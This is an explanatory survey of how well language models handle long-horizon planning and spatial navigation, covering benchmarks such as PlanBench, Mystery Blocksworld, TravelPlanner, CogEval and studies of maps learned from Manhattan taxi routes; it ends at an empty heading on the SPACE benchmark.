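# Long-horizon planning and spatial navigation in frontier language models

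## What long-horizon planning and spatial navigation mean

Long-horizon planning means choosing and ordering many actions that depend on one another to reach a goal. Spatial navigation means knowing where one is and how to get somewhere else. People do both every day with little effort. Since about 2022, researchers have been testing whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do the same.

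The usual view has been that frontier language models are bad at both long-horizon planning and spatial navigation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an official survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and guided by more than 100 experts, listed "reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors in longer workflows" among the things that leading systems still struggled with. Its chapter on current capabilities added long-term planning, keeping to a coherent strategy over many steps, and adapting to unexpected obstacles, such as a pop-up advertisement, which could derail an entire task on the web.

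The evidence behind those passages dates from before December 2025, which is old for this field. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests whether AI systems can turn about 20 interior photographs of an apartment into a floor plan, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now matches the human baseline. This one result doesn't refute the claim, but it suggests that each part of the claim needs checking separately, because "planning" and "physical space" each cover several abilities that may improve at different speeds.

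Forecasts of autonomous AI depend on these abilities. To do research or control a robot without supervision, a system has to maintain a plan for hours or days and notice when events depart from it. Skill at single steps won't make up for failing at that. A study from the evaluation organisation METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

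### An errand with a closed bridge

Suppose a man wants to get a parcel to his sister by evening. The parcel is at a depot across the river, where the staff will release it only if he shows a delivery card and pays a customs fee in cash. So he has to take the card from a kitchen drawer, withdraw cash at the bank, drive over the bridge to the depot, pay the fee, collect the parcel and drive to his sister's house. After getting the card and the cash, he finds that the police have closed the bridge.

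The *state* is everything about the situation that matters to the errand at a given moment, such as where he is, what he is carrying, whether he has paid, and which roads are open. An *action* changes the state, and most actions are possible only in some states (he can't pay without cash). The *goal* is a condition that the final state has to meet, which here is that the parcel is at his sister's house. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, each possible in the state the previous action produces.

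Let $T(s, a)$ be the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$. A plan from the starting state $s_0$ is a list $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in which every $a_i$ is possible in $s_{i-1}$, each new state is $s_i = T(s_{i-1}, a_i)$, and $s_n$ meets the goal. Because each state depends on the one before it, if one state differs from what the planner expected, every later action may become impossible, even though those actions were sound when the planner chose them.

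The *horizon* of the errand is six steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, defines a horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions between the start of a task and its completion. This makes it a property of the task, not of whoever attempts it. Other researchers, including METR, measure the horizon by the time a skilled person would need, which might be an hour for this errand. The two measures can differ greatly. Sorting a pack of cards takes dozens of moves but only a few minutes, while a chess problem three moves deep can take an evening.

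### What a single score can hide

Delivering the parcel takes several abilities. *Finding the plan* means working out the six steps and their order. *Execution* means carrying out steps that are already known, which is all the man would have to do if his sister had written him a list. *State tracking* means keeping an accurate record of the situation after each action. Without it, he might drive to the bank twice. *Replanning* means making a new plan from the present state after a surprise. It depends on state tracking, because the man has to know that he already has the card and the cash to realize that he needs only a new way across the river. If he has lost track, he may go home and start again.

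Tests often mix long-horizon planning and spatial navigation. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, planning benchmarks require a model to put actions in sequence, keep track of what has already happened, avoid invalid actions and stay consistent as problems get longer. In PlanBench, one of the benchmarks in the survey, the model receives a structured description of a problem, such as a stack of blocks to rearrange, and has to write out the full plan in one go. The researchers then compare the number of problems it solves with the number solved by LAMA, a classical planning program that searches systematically through possible states.

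A model scores zero on such a problem whether it had no idea how to solve it or had the right idea and then misremembered which block was on top at the fourteenth move. A small chance of error at each step adds up over many steps, so even a model that knows what to do can fail a long problem. These problems don't test replanning, because nothing unexpected happens to the blocks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) sorts the failures in 27 papers on AI agents into six clusters, and it separates building a plan from keeping track of state over a long run. Each cluster represents a distinct stage between an agent's reasoning and its actions. To support the division, the paper cites studies of long tasks that had independently identified the growing record of past events as a separate bottleneck.

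Spatial navigation can likewise be divided into separate abilities. One is recognising a scene, such as knowing that this building is the bank. Another is judging direction and distance, such as knowing that the river is about 300 metres ahead and a little to the right. A third is taking another viewpoint, such as working out what someone facing you from across the river would see, with left and right reversed.

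Descriptions such as "ahead" and "on my left" are *egocentric*. They locate things relative to the viewer, so they go out of date whenever the viewer turns. An *allocentric* description, such as "the depot is north of the river", locates places by their fixed relations to one another and stays true wherever the speaker stands. To turn egocentric descriptions into allocentric ones, a traveller has to keep track of every turn and distance along the way, which is again state tracking, with the traveller's position as the state.

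A *cognitive map* is a representation of a place that supports new routes, including shortcuts and detours, as well as routes already seen. With the bridge closed, the man is stuck if he learned the way to the depot as a series of turns. If he has a cognitive map of the town, he may realise that a second bridge downstream comes out behind the depot, though he has never driven that way. When a model fails to find a detour like this, the fault may lie in its replanning or in its map, which makes planning and navigation hard to test separately.

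*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, a 2025 paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, introduced SPACE, a benchmark that tests some of these abilities separately. It has separate tasks for large-scale mapping, which animals need to cross terrain, and for small-scale reasoning about the shapes and layouts of objects, as well as tasks for spatial attention and memory. Models at the time performed near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition.

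### How a language model acts

A language model by itself only continues a text. It produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on the text before it. To make the model act, developers put a *harness* around it, which many papers call a scaffold. The harness is software that gives the model a description of the situation, picks out the command in its reply, carries it out and adds the result to the text. Then the model writes again. The command might be "go north" in a game, or a request to open a web page. Albayaydh and colleagues trace the usual form of this loop to ReAct, a 2023 method that cycles through a written thought, an action and an observation from the environment.

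On each call, the model has only what the harness passes to it. Its *context window* is the amount it can take in at once, measured in tokens, which limits how much of the past it can see. When the record of a long task outgrows the window, the harness has to delete the older parts, summarise them, or store them somewhere the model can look them up. In the errand, the man would be working from a notepad of fixed size, and if the line "drew cash at the bank" were gone from the page, he would not know that he had been there.

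Chen and colleagues criticise researchers for conflating long context, which is a property of the model, with a long horizon, which is a property of the task, and long-term memory, which is a property of the whole system. A harness that summarises earlier steps can help a model with a short context window complete a long task, though the summaries may omit a detail that matters later. Even a model with a very large window retains nothing from earlier sessions if every session starts blank.

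The model also does not reliably use everything that fits in its context window. Albayaydh and colleagues cite work on web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks were placed within a longer history, even though the relevant information was still in the window. In most of the failures, the agents had lost track of the original objective and were repeating themselves.

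A score on any interactive test therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Memory settings are among the factors that can change the result. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and they count separating the model's contribution from the harness's among the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

### Why two scores are often not comparable

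Stanford HAI warns that nonstandard prompting and developers' secrecy have made comparisons between models unreliable, and that outside testers sometimes get lower scores than developers report. Comparisons between benchmarks are even less reliable because benchmark designers chose to test different things.

One choice is whether to present a task as text or as an image. A model that fails a maze shown as a picture may only have misread a wall. The SPACE benchmark presents many of its tasks in both forms so that it can test text-only models as well as models that also accept images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of the newest models on questions that people find easy and found that 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. For *Earthborne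 Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI chose a wilderness board game made up almost entirely of cards, which models play repeatedly, so that weak vision would not hold them back. A good result on it is evidence of long-horizon strategy but almost no evidence of navigation ability.

Tasks also differ in whether the model gives one answer or acts step by step. In PlanBench, the model submits a whole plan at once, so it gets no feedback and an early mistake ruins the rest of the plan. ARC-AGI-3, described in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, is a set of turn-based games in which the model gets no instructions and has to explore and learn from what each move does. Feedback makes it easier to know the current state, but each turn adds to the record and gives the model another chance to stray from the goal.

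Step-by-step tests also differ in whether the environment keeps changing while the model thinks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 479*, describes Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 games and web tasks that researchers can run with the environment paused while the model thinks, running in real time, or advancing by a fixed amount for each token the model writes. In the last two modes, a model can lose a game by deliberating too long, even if it reasons carefully.

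Access to tools may change a model's score more than anything else. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning multi-day itineraries under many simultaneous constraints, Albayaydh and colleagues report a success rate of 0.6% for GPT-4, about 10% for later reasoning models (models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer), and about 65% for reasoning models combined with outside programs that check the plan. These models are old, but the jump from 10% to 65% is still informative because much of it comes from the checking programs. Scores are also hard to interpret when a model can write code. If it programs a search through all possible states, the test measures whether it can describe the problem correctly to a computer. That skill is useful, and arguably the one that matters in practice, but the tool-free version measures whether the model can do the search itself.

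Scores also depend on how a test defines success. Some tests count only whether the model reached the goal. Others, such as ARC-AGI-3, compare its number of actions with a human's, so a model that finishes a game by a roundabout route can still score poorly. Results also change with the reliability required. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the top five models got 96% to 98% on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and close variants of a question. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a larger gap in software work, where the best systems of 2025 could complete tasks of just over two hours at a 50% success rate, but only 25-minute tasks at 80%. Difficulty settings can also change results within a single game. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Epoch AI's Simon Chen (2026) found that models won more than 90% of games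 at this card game's easiest setting and at most 20% at its hardest.

The meaning of "human level" depends on which humans are tested. Stanford HAI compares models with the best human expert on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures (88.6%), and with a group of expert validators on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (81.2%). A model that scored 88% on both would be just below human level on MMMU and well above it on GPQA. In a navigation test, the people might be taxi drivers, students, or hurried online workers. They may also do the task rather badly. Gemini 4 Carbon equalled the human score on Blueprint-Bench 2, but that score is 0.586 on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and a perfect floor plan gets 1.

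## 2022 to 2024: block-stacking puzzles and the first failures of planning

The first systematic evidence that language models plan badly came from block-stacking puzzles. Earlier claims that models could plan had mostly rested on everyday tasks, such as planning a menu or a wedding, where judges can hardly tell planning from recall and tend to accept any plausible answer. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo et al., 2022) instead used puzzles of the kind found in the International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planning programs. These puzzles have complete rules, so a program can check every answer.

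### A three-block problem

Blocksworld is the simpler of PlanBench's two original puzzle types. A hand moves coloured blocks one at a time between a table and stacks. In one example, a blue block starts on top of a red one, and a yellow block stands alone on the table. The goal is to have red on yellow and yellow on blue.

Researchers write such problems in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the field's standard notation. As Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a PDDL specification has two parts. The domain file defines the possible relations between objects and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. For the three blocks, the task file is:

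```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects red blue yellow)
  (:init (ontable red) (ontable yellow) (on blue red)
         (clear blue) (clear yellow) (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on red yellow) (on yellow blue))))
```

Each item after "init" is a fact that holds at the start, and anything not listed is false. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. The domain file contains four actions. Each has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

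| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x | x is on the table; x is clear; hand is empty |
| Put down x | hand holds x | x is on the table; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x; y is clear |
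| Unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty |

The shortest valid plan has six actions:

1. Unstack blue from red.
2. Put down blue.
3. Pick up yellow.
4. Stack yellow on blue.
5. Pick up red.
6. Stack red on yellow.

PlanBench checks plans with a validator called VAL, which simulates them starting from the list of facts in the task file. The first action requires blue to be on red, blue to be clear and the hand to be empty. All three facts are in the list, so VAL deletes them and adds that the hand holds blue and that red is clear. It then checks the second action against the updated list, and so on. After the sixth action, VAL passes the plan if the list contains both goal facts.

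Now suppose a planner puts blue down and then immediately stacks red on yellow, because that is half of the goal. The move is legal, but it deletes the fact that yellow is clear. When the planner next tries to pick up yellow, a precondition is missing and VAL rejects the plan. The planner should have looked two moves ahead and moved yellow before stacking red on it.

VAL also accepts plans that are longer than necessary. In one of PlanBench's sample problems, GPT-4 used six actions where four would have been enough, and the plan still counted as a success.

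### The scores, and what happened when the names changed

The main test set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, which need between 2 and 16 actions. GPT-4 solved 206 of them (34.3%) after seeing one worked example. People found the puzzles much easier. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up in which 50 participants tried one problem each, and 39 (78%) produced a valid plan. Of those 39, 35 found a shortest plan without being asked to.

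Part of GPT-4's difficulty was keeping track of the blocks. In a separate PlanBench test, the model receives a sequence of legal actions and only has to say how the blocks end up arranged. GPT-4 got 191 of 600 right, slightly fewer than when it had to find the plan itself. About 39% of GPT-4's plans still didn't reach the goal when the researchers ignored all preconditions and all the facts that actions should have deleted, so illegal moves don't explain all of its planning failures.

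The more influential experiment was Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the logic of the puzzle and changes the words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A clear block is a "province", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block on top of another "craves" it. If red is object a and blue is object b, the first action of the plan above becomes "feast object b from object a". This is legal if object b craves object a, object b is a province, and there is harmony. The prompt states all these rules. Renaming doesn't change the problem for a classical planner, so the planning researcher Drew McDermott had introduced disguised puzzles of this kind to the competition in 1998 to check that programs weren't tuned to familiar ones.

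An essay in Communications of the ACM explained the purpose of changing the names by comparison with the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested analytical thinking the first time an interviewer asked it, but now it mostly tests whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. The new names were meant to make such preparation useless.

Models did far worse on the renamed version of the puzzles. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each model solved, using the updated results in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024).

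| Model | Plain names, no example | Renamed, no example | Renamed, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | 21 |

The best model solved 62.6% of the plain block-stacking puzzles, but no model reached 5% on the renamed versions. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that any success came from matching patterns, because reasoning "should be robust to name change".

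Later models did much better on problems with both ordinary and disguised names. The same 2024 paper reported that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Corrêa and colleagues then tested models on far harder tasks from eight types of puzzle, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks with ordinary names and 231 when random strings replaced every name. The best classical planner solved 234. GPT-4.1, an earlier model, solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random strings.

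### Would people fail the renamed puzzles too?

Critics replied that Mystery Blocksworld was unfair. The LessWrong writer eggsyntax, in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), objected that the new names conflicted with normal English usage. For example, "pain object" was a fact, and one object could "feast" another. A second version of the test used random strings of letters and digits as names, which eggsyntax thought would be nearly incomprehensible to a human as well. If people would also fail, the models' failure is little evidence about whether they can reason.

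The original studies can't settle this because they tested people only on the plain puzzles. Older work in psychology gives the reply some support. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reviews experiments on disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. In one version, monsters pass globes to each other; in another, they change the sizes of the globes they hold. The possible states and moves correspond exactly, yet people took up to 16 times as long on the hardest version as on the easiest. The difference came mostly from the effort of remembering the rules and picturing each move to check that it was legal. These disguises changed the whole story, so they may have added more difficulty than new names alone would. But they do show that puzzles with identical logic can differ in how hard they are for people.

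However, one experiment counts heavily against the reply. Valmeekam and colleagues included in the prompt a key for translating the puzzle back into ordinary Blocksworld terms. A person with that key could rewrite the problem, solve the plain version and translate the answer back. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the plain puzzles and was good at translation, so its score should have risen to near 35%, but it reached only 10%. Awkward English can't explain that gap. GPT-4 apparently could not reliably combine translation and puzzle-solving, though it could do each separately.

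Later research suggests that the choice of words matters, though not quite as the critics thought. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, rewrote 300 four-block puzzles with 15 different sets of names. The accuracy of QwQ-32B, a small reasoning model, ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the set. Accuracy was lowest when the substitutes formed a sensible story, such as planting and harvesting, and higher when they were incoherent. The meaning of the substitutes seems to have hurt accuracy more than bad grammar did. The random strings were a poor test because QwQ-32B still recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, probably from a version in its training data.

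Renaming still lowers scores. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the terms that describe the state, a few at a time, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with none replaced to 40.0% with all replaced. The drop is substantial, but 40.0% is still far above the near-zero scores of 2023. eggsyntax had been undecided in June 2024, but a later note on the same post says that within four months essentially all of the post's most compelling sceptical evidence no longer held for frontier models.

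### Explanation one: matching patterns instead of searching

A classical planner searches for a plan by trying actions, following where they lead and backing out of dead ends. Subbarao Kambhampati, who led much of the PlanBench work, argued that language models do something closer to "approximate retrieval", producing text that resembles plans they have seen. GPT-4's errors were consistent with this, because a search program would be expected to do better on problems with shorter solutions, and GPT-4 did not reliably do so.

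Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, looked for the same habit in other multi-step problems. They drew each solution as a graph in which every node is an intermediate result that depends on earlier nodes. In long multiplication, for instance, the final sum depends on the partial products, which depend on products of single digits. For each node, they counted how often the whole chain of computation leading to it appeared in the training data. The chains appeared more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. Dziri and colleagues inferred that the models had memorised fragments of solutions and were joining them together. If so, a model may look competent on familiar problems and then fail abruptly once a problem needs a fragment it hasn't seen.

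The evidence is a correlation, and common fragments might simply be easier. But the account does predict the Mystery Blocksworld result, since renaming removes the familiar fragments and changes nothing else. The results of further training also fit the account. Valmeekam and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 Blocksworld problems and their solutions, and it still solved only 122 of the 600 test problems. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a model trained specifically for planning scored 0% on renamed blocks and tended to revert to the original action names, which the new puzzle did not contain. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati argued that even a success after such training would prove little, because the training turns planning into a memory task.

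This explanation fits GPT-4 fairly well, but it doesn't hold as a limit on language models in general. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning on the tasks with random names and found that the model often identified four of the eight puzzle types, so memory may have helped with those. It never identified the other four types, yet it solved 134 tasks of those types with random names, compared with 141 with ordinary names.

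### Explanation two: a shortcut that hides the decision that matters

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, located the problem in how models learn. Their example is a path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length lead out from one central node. Here is one with three arms:

```
S → a → b → c
S → d → e → f
S → g → h → k
```

The model receives the connections in shuffled order, along with the start S and a goal, say f. It has to write the path from S to f, which is S, d, e, f. The path is easy to find by working backwards from f, because only e leads to f, only d leads to e, and only S leads to d. Reversing that sequence gives the answer.

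Standard training, known as teacher forcing, shows the model the correct answer up to some point and scores its prediction of the next token. If $G$ is the problem and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the nodes after the start, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(r_i \mid G, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

In the term for e, the model already sees the correct d. Because d has only one onward connection, the model can look up that connection and copy out e without considering the goal. Once e is visible, it can find f in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.

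The model learns the cheat easily, and the terms for e and f then fall almost to zero. Those terms could have taught it, one step at a time, to trace the path back from the goal. Only the term for d remains. The cheat is useless there because S has three onward connections, and choosing between them requires the complete backward trace. The model now has to learn that whole procedure from feedback on a single token. It fails, and instead gives each arm a probability of one third.

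When the model has to answer by itself, it isn't given the d that would show which arm to take, so it picks one at random and follows it correctly to the end. Two times out of three, the path is legal but ends in the wrong place. More data won't help, because the cheat of following an arm once it is given fits the easy tokens in any number of examples.

The third action of the three-block plan requires a similar choice. Once blue is on the table, the model can pick up yellow or red, and it must consider the rest of the tower to determine which is right. In the finished plans used to train a model, every later step comes after the right choice has been made.

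Some experimental evidence supported blaming teacher forcing. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) recounts that models could learn the task, though not consistently, when training hid the earlier part of the answer. But the argument doesn't explain the Mystery Blocksworld results. Renaming leaves the hard choices in the same places, so if hidden choices were the whole problem, models should have scored about equally badly on the plain and renamed puzzles.

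Bachmann and Nagarajan also conjectured that the limitation might extend to more complex planning, but this did not hold for later models. Corrêa and colleagues found that several frontier models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, and that GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps. They attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 to training aimed at reasoning. These findings are compatible with the path-star result, which is about models that have to commit to the first step immediately. A model that writes out its working can trace the path back from f before it commits to d.

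### TravelPlanner, and the proposal to add a checker

Block puzzles are artificial, and a model that is bad at them might still be good at planning a holiday. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,225 travel requests, 1,000 of them in the test set. The requests were grouped by trip length and number of hard constraints. The model had to look up information with several tools, then write an itinerary that satisfied the traveller's requirements and common sense.

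GPT-4's 0.6% success rate was so low partly because a plan had to meet every constraint to pass. A planner that met each of ten independent constraints 60% of the time would meet all ten in only 0.6% of its plans. The low score therefore means that nearly all the itineraries had at least one fault, not that they were nonsense.

Reasoning models have also beaten this result, especially with outside checkers, but progress on itineraries has been uneven. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 98.4% for Gemini 3 Flash but 5.3% for GPT-5.4 on the trip-planning task in Natural Plan, another 2024 benchmark. Newer tests such as *Trip+* (2026) also change the traveller's requests and circumstances along the way.

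Kambhampati's group, who were sceptical that language models could plan, proposed adding a checker in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In an LLM-Modulo system, the language model proposes a plan and an external program such as VAL tests it. If the plan fails, the program reports the fault, for example that the yellow block is not clear at the fifth action, and the model tries again. The system releases only plans that pass, so every plan it releases is correct if the formal description of the problem is correct. However, the system may never find a plan that passes.

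The group wanted a program to check the plans because a person who keeps hinting at what is wrong may end up doing the planning. GPT-4 was also a poor judge of plans, giving a correct verdict and explanation on only 58.6% of PlanBench's verification problems.

Valmeekam and colleagues had already tried the loop in 2023, giving GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of feedback on problems it had failed. GPT-4 then solved 41 of 50 plain Blocksworld problems, in under four rounds on average, and 35 of 50 in Logistics, a puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane. It solved only 5 of 50 in Mystery Blocksworld. The checker could point out a mistake, but GPT-4 still had to find a better plan, which it rarely did when the problem lacked familiar words.

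A classical planner can also do the search. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's faulty plans to LPG, a program that repairs a draft plan step by step. On plain Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's draft, compared with 15.8 when it started from nothing. On the renamed version, the draft did not reduce the number of steps. Alternatively, the model can write the problem in PDDL and a planner can do all the solving. Fast Downward, a standard planner, solved all 600 problems in both versions, taking about a quarter of a second on each.

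Adding a classical planner still helps some language models much more than others. La Malfa and colleagues built a system in which a language model writes and corrects the PDDL and a classical planner solves it. On PlanBench's Mystery Blocksworld, the system raised GPT-5.4's score from 33.3% to 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 97.0% to 97.3%. Classical planners still need less computation, often finishing in seconds on one processor. Corrêa and colleagues say the planners also remain decisively better at finding the shortest possible plan.

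## 2023 to 2025: whether language models hold a map of a place

A blocked street, like the closed bridge in the parcel errand, can reveal whether a driver has a cognitive map or knows only a route. Take a town with nine junctions joined by two-way streets:

```
A — B — C
|   |   |
D — E — F
|   |   |
G — H — I
```

A woman drives from A to I every morning through B, C and F. She has also driven from B to H and from D to F, both times through E. One morning, roadworks close the street between C and F. None of her usual routes gets around the closure, but with a cognitive map she can go back to B, south to E, east to F and south to I. She has driven every street on this detour, but on separate journeys. To combine them, she has to know that the E on the way to H is the same place as the E on the way to F.

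The idea of a cognitive map comes from the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rodents. Animals that had explored a maze with no reward in it could quickly find the shortest route to a reward added later. Since 2023, researchers have adapted tests like these for language models.

### Rooms and doors described in text

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) turned experiments on human planning into written puzzles. One puzzle describes a lobby with doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds $50. The model must choose which room to enter from the lobby to make the most money. The answer is room 2, which the model can find just by comparing two routes that the prompt describes in full.

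Then the researchers changed the building. In one version, the door from room 3 now leads to room 6 and the door from room 4 leads to room 5, so room 1 becomes the right choice. The shortcut version adds a room 7 that opens directly onto room 6. In the detour version, the usual door to the $50 no longer opens, and the route goes through new rooms 7 and 8 instead.

The team tested eight models on six layouts, sometimes replacing the rooms with people or objects. GPT-4 scored 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was next to the start, 0.82 when it was two steps away and 0.55 when it was three. It scored 0.55 on ordinary detours and 0.56 on ordinary shortcuts. A prompt to reason step by step raised the shortcut score to 1.00, but GPT-4 stayed at about 0.5 on shortcuts that involved teleporting between rooms.

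The worst failures came on layouts made of densely linked clusters of rooms. Models used doors that did not exist, took needlessly long routes or went round in circles. More than a fifth of GPT-4's four-step plans included a nonexistent link. When asked for the shortest path to a room one cluster away, GPT-4 failed all 30 times at its least random setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at the other settings.

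Size alone doesn't explain this, because the models did better on 12 rooms in parallel lines than on seven rooms in a branching tree. Momennejad and colleagues think the difference comes from how much of each route the prompt includes. For a simple layout, the prompt contains every complete route, so the model can copy one and change a step. For the clusters, it contains only single links, and the model has to assemble the route itself. They concluded that the models were reusing routes and had no cognitive map.

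That conclusion may be too strong. The models did well when asked to list connected rooms, so they could recover the facts that make up a map but failed to use them to plan. The study also had no human baseline for the written puzzles, which may be harder than the videos and picture sequences in the original experiments. All the scores are for 2023 models, and no CogEval results for 2026 models have been found.

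### A map of Manhattan learned from taxi rides

While CogEval describes the building in the prompt, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a model could work out a map from journeys alone. They trained small models from scratch only on taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride consisted of a start, a destination and a sequence of compass directions. Some models learned from the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, some from slight variations on them, and some from random routes.

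The models seemed to have learned the city's layout. They produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time between pairs of places that had not occurred together in training. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of cases.

Legal moves can be weak evidence of knowledge, though. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high. A player who knows nothing about the board and picks columns at random will almost always make a legal move, because the columns are rarely full.

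So the researchers used a stricter test, called compression. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the nine-junction town, it shouldn't matter whether the woman reached E from B or from D. A perfect map would score 1. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

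They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They had the model write routes for 6,400 pairs of places, put every intersection at its true location, and followed each route move by move. They used a real street if one led in the direction the model gave. Otherwise they added one, with limits on its length and on how many streets could meet at a junction. The finished map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. The researchers then took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate as the model's own. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors could not explain the distortions in the model's map.

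Finally, they tested detours by replacing some of each model's turns, rather than by closing streets. Each replacement was the legal turn that the model rated least likely, chosen so that it could still reach the destination. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 6%. The model trained on random walks was far more robust, with 93% valid routes when half its turns were replaced and 51% when three quarters were.

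These results show that valid routes don't prove a model has a coherent map. A model can do very well on ordinary journeys with knowledge that becomes useless when it has to leave its usual paths. Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in general-purpose language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often gave different answers about what could follow two sets of clues that meant the same thing.

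Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) showed in *World Modeling in Transformers* that invalid routes don't prove the absence of a map either. They found an accurate map of Manhattan in the random-walk model's internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use this activity to identify the taxi's location at least 90% of the time. In 89.2% of cases, they could also predict which intersection a legal move would lead to.

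The model was using this map. In one experiment, the researchers edited the model's internal representation of the taxi's position, replacing the taxi's intersection with a different one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 scenes, the model then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position, which it never did without the edit.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the random-walk model makes errors because it loses track of which intersection it is at. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. After many moves, with the destination still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for another can take over. The model may then choose a turn that would be legal only somewhere else. The test routes made this more likely because their start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9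 in training. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Many detours still failed for some other reason.

The compression test also gave the wrong result for the random-walk model. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair ending at the same place. The model identified its location correctly after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test.

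The original conclusion still holds for the model trained on shortest routes, because Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from its internal activity. That model gave nearly perfect directions despite its poor map, and it was the model with the good map that produced the tangle.

The training data seem to account for much of the difference. Training on random routes produced a far better map than training on efficient ones. The random-walk model also had about 30 times as many rides to learn from and was much larger, but size alone doesn't explain its better map, because an equally large model trained on varied shortest routes had a poor one. All these models learned only from taxi rides, so the findings provide little direct evidence about what a frontier model knows of Manhattan. But they are a reason to distrust any test that infers a model's map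 from its routes.

### SPACE: classic tests of spatial ability

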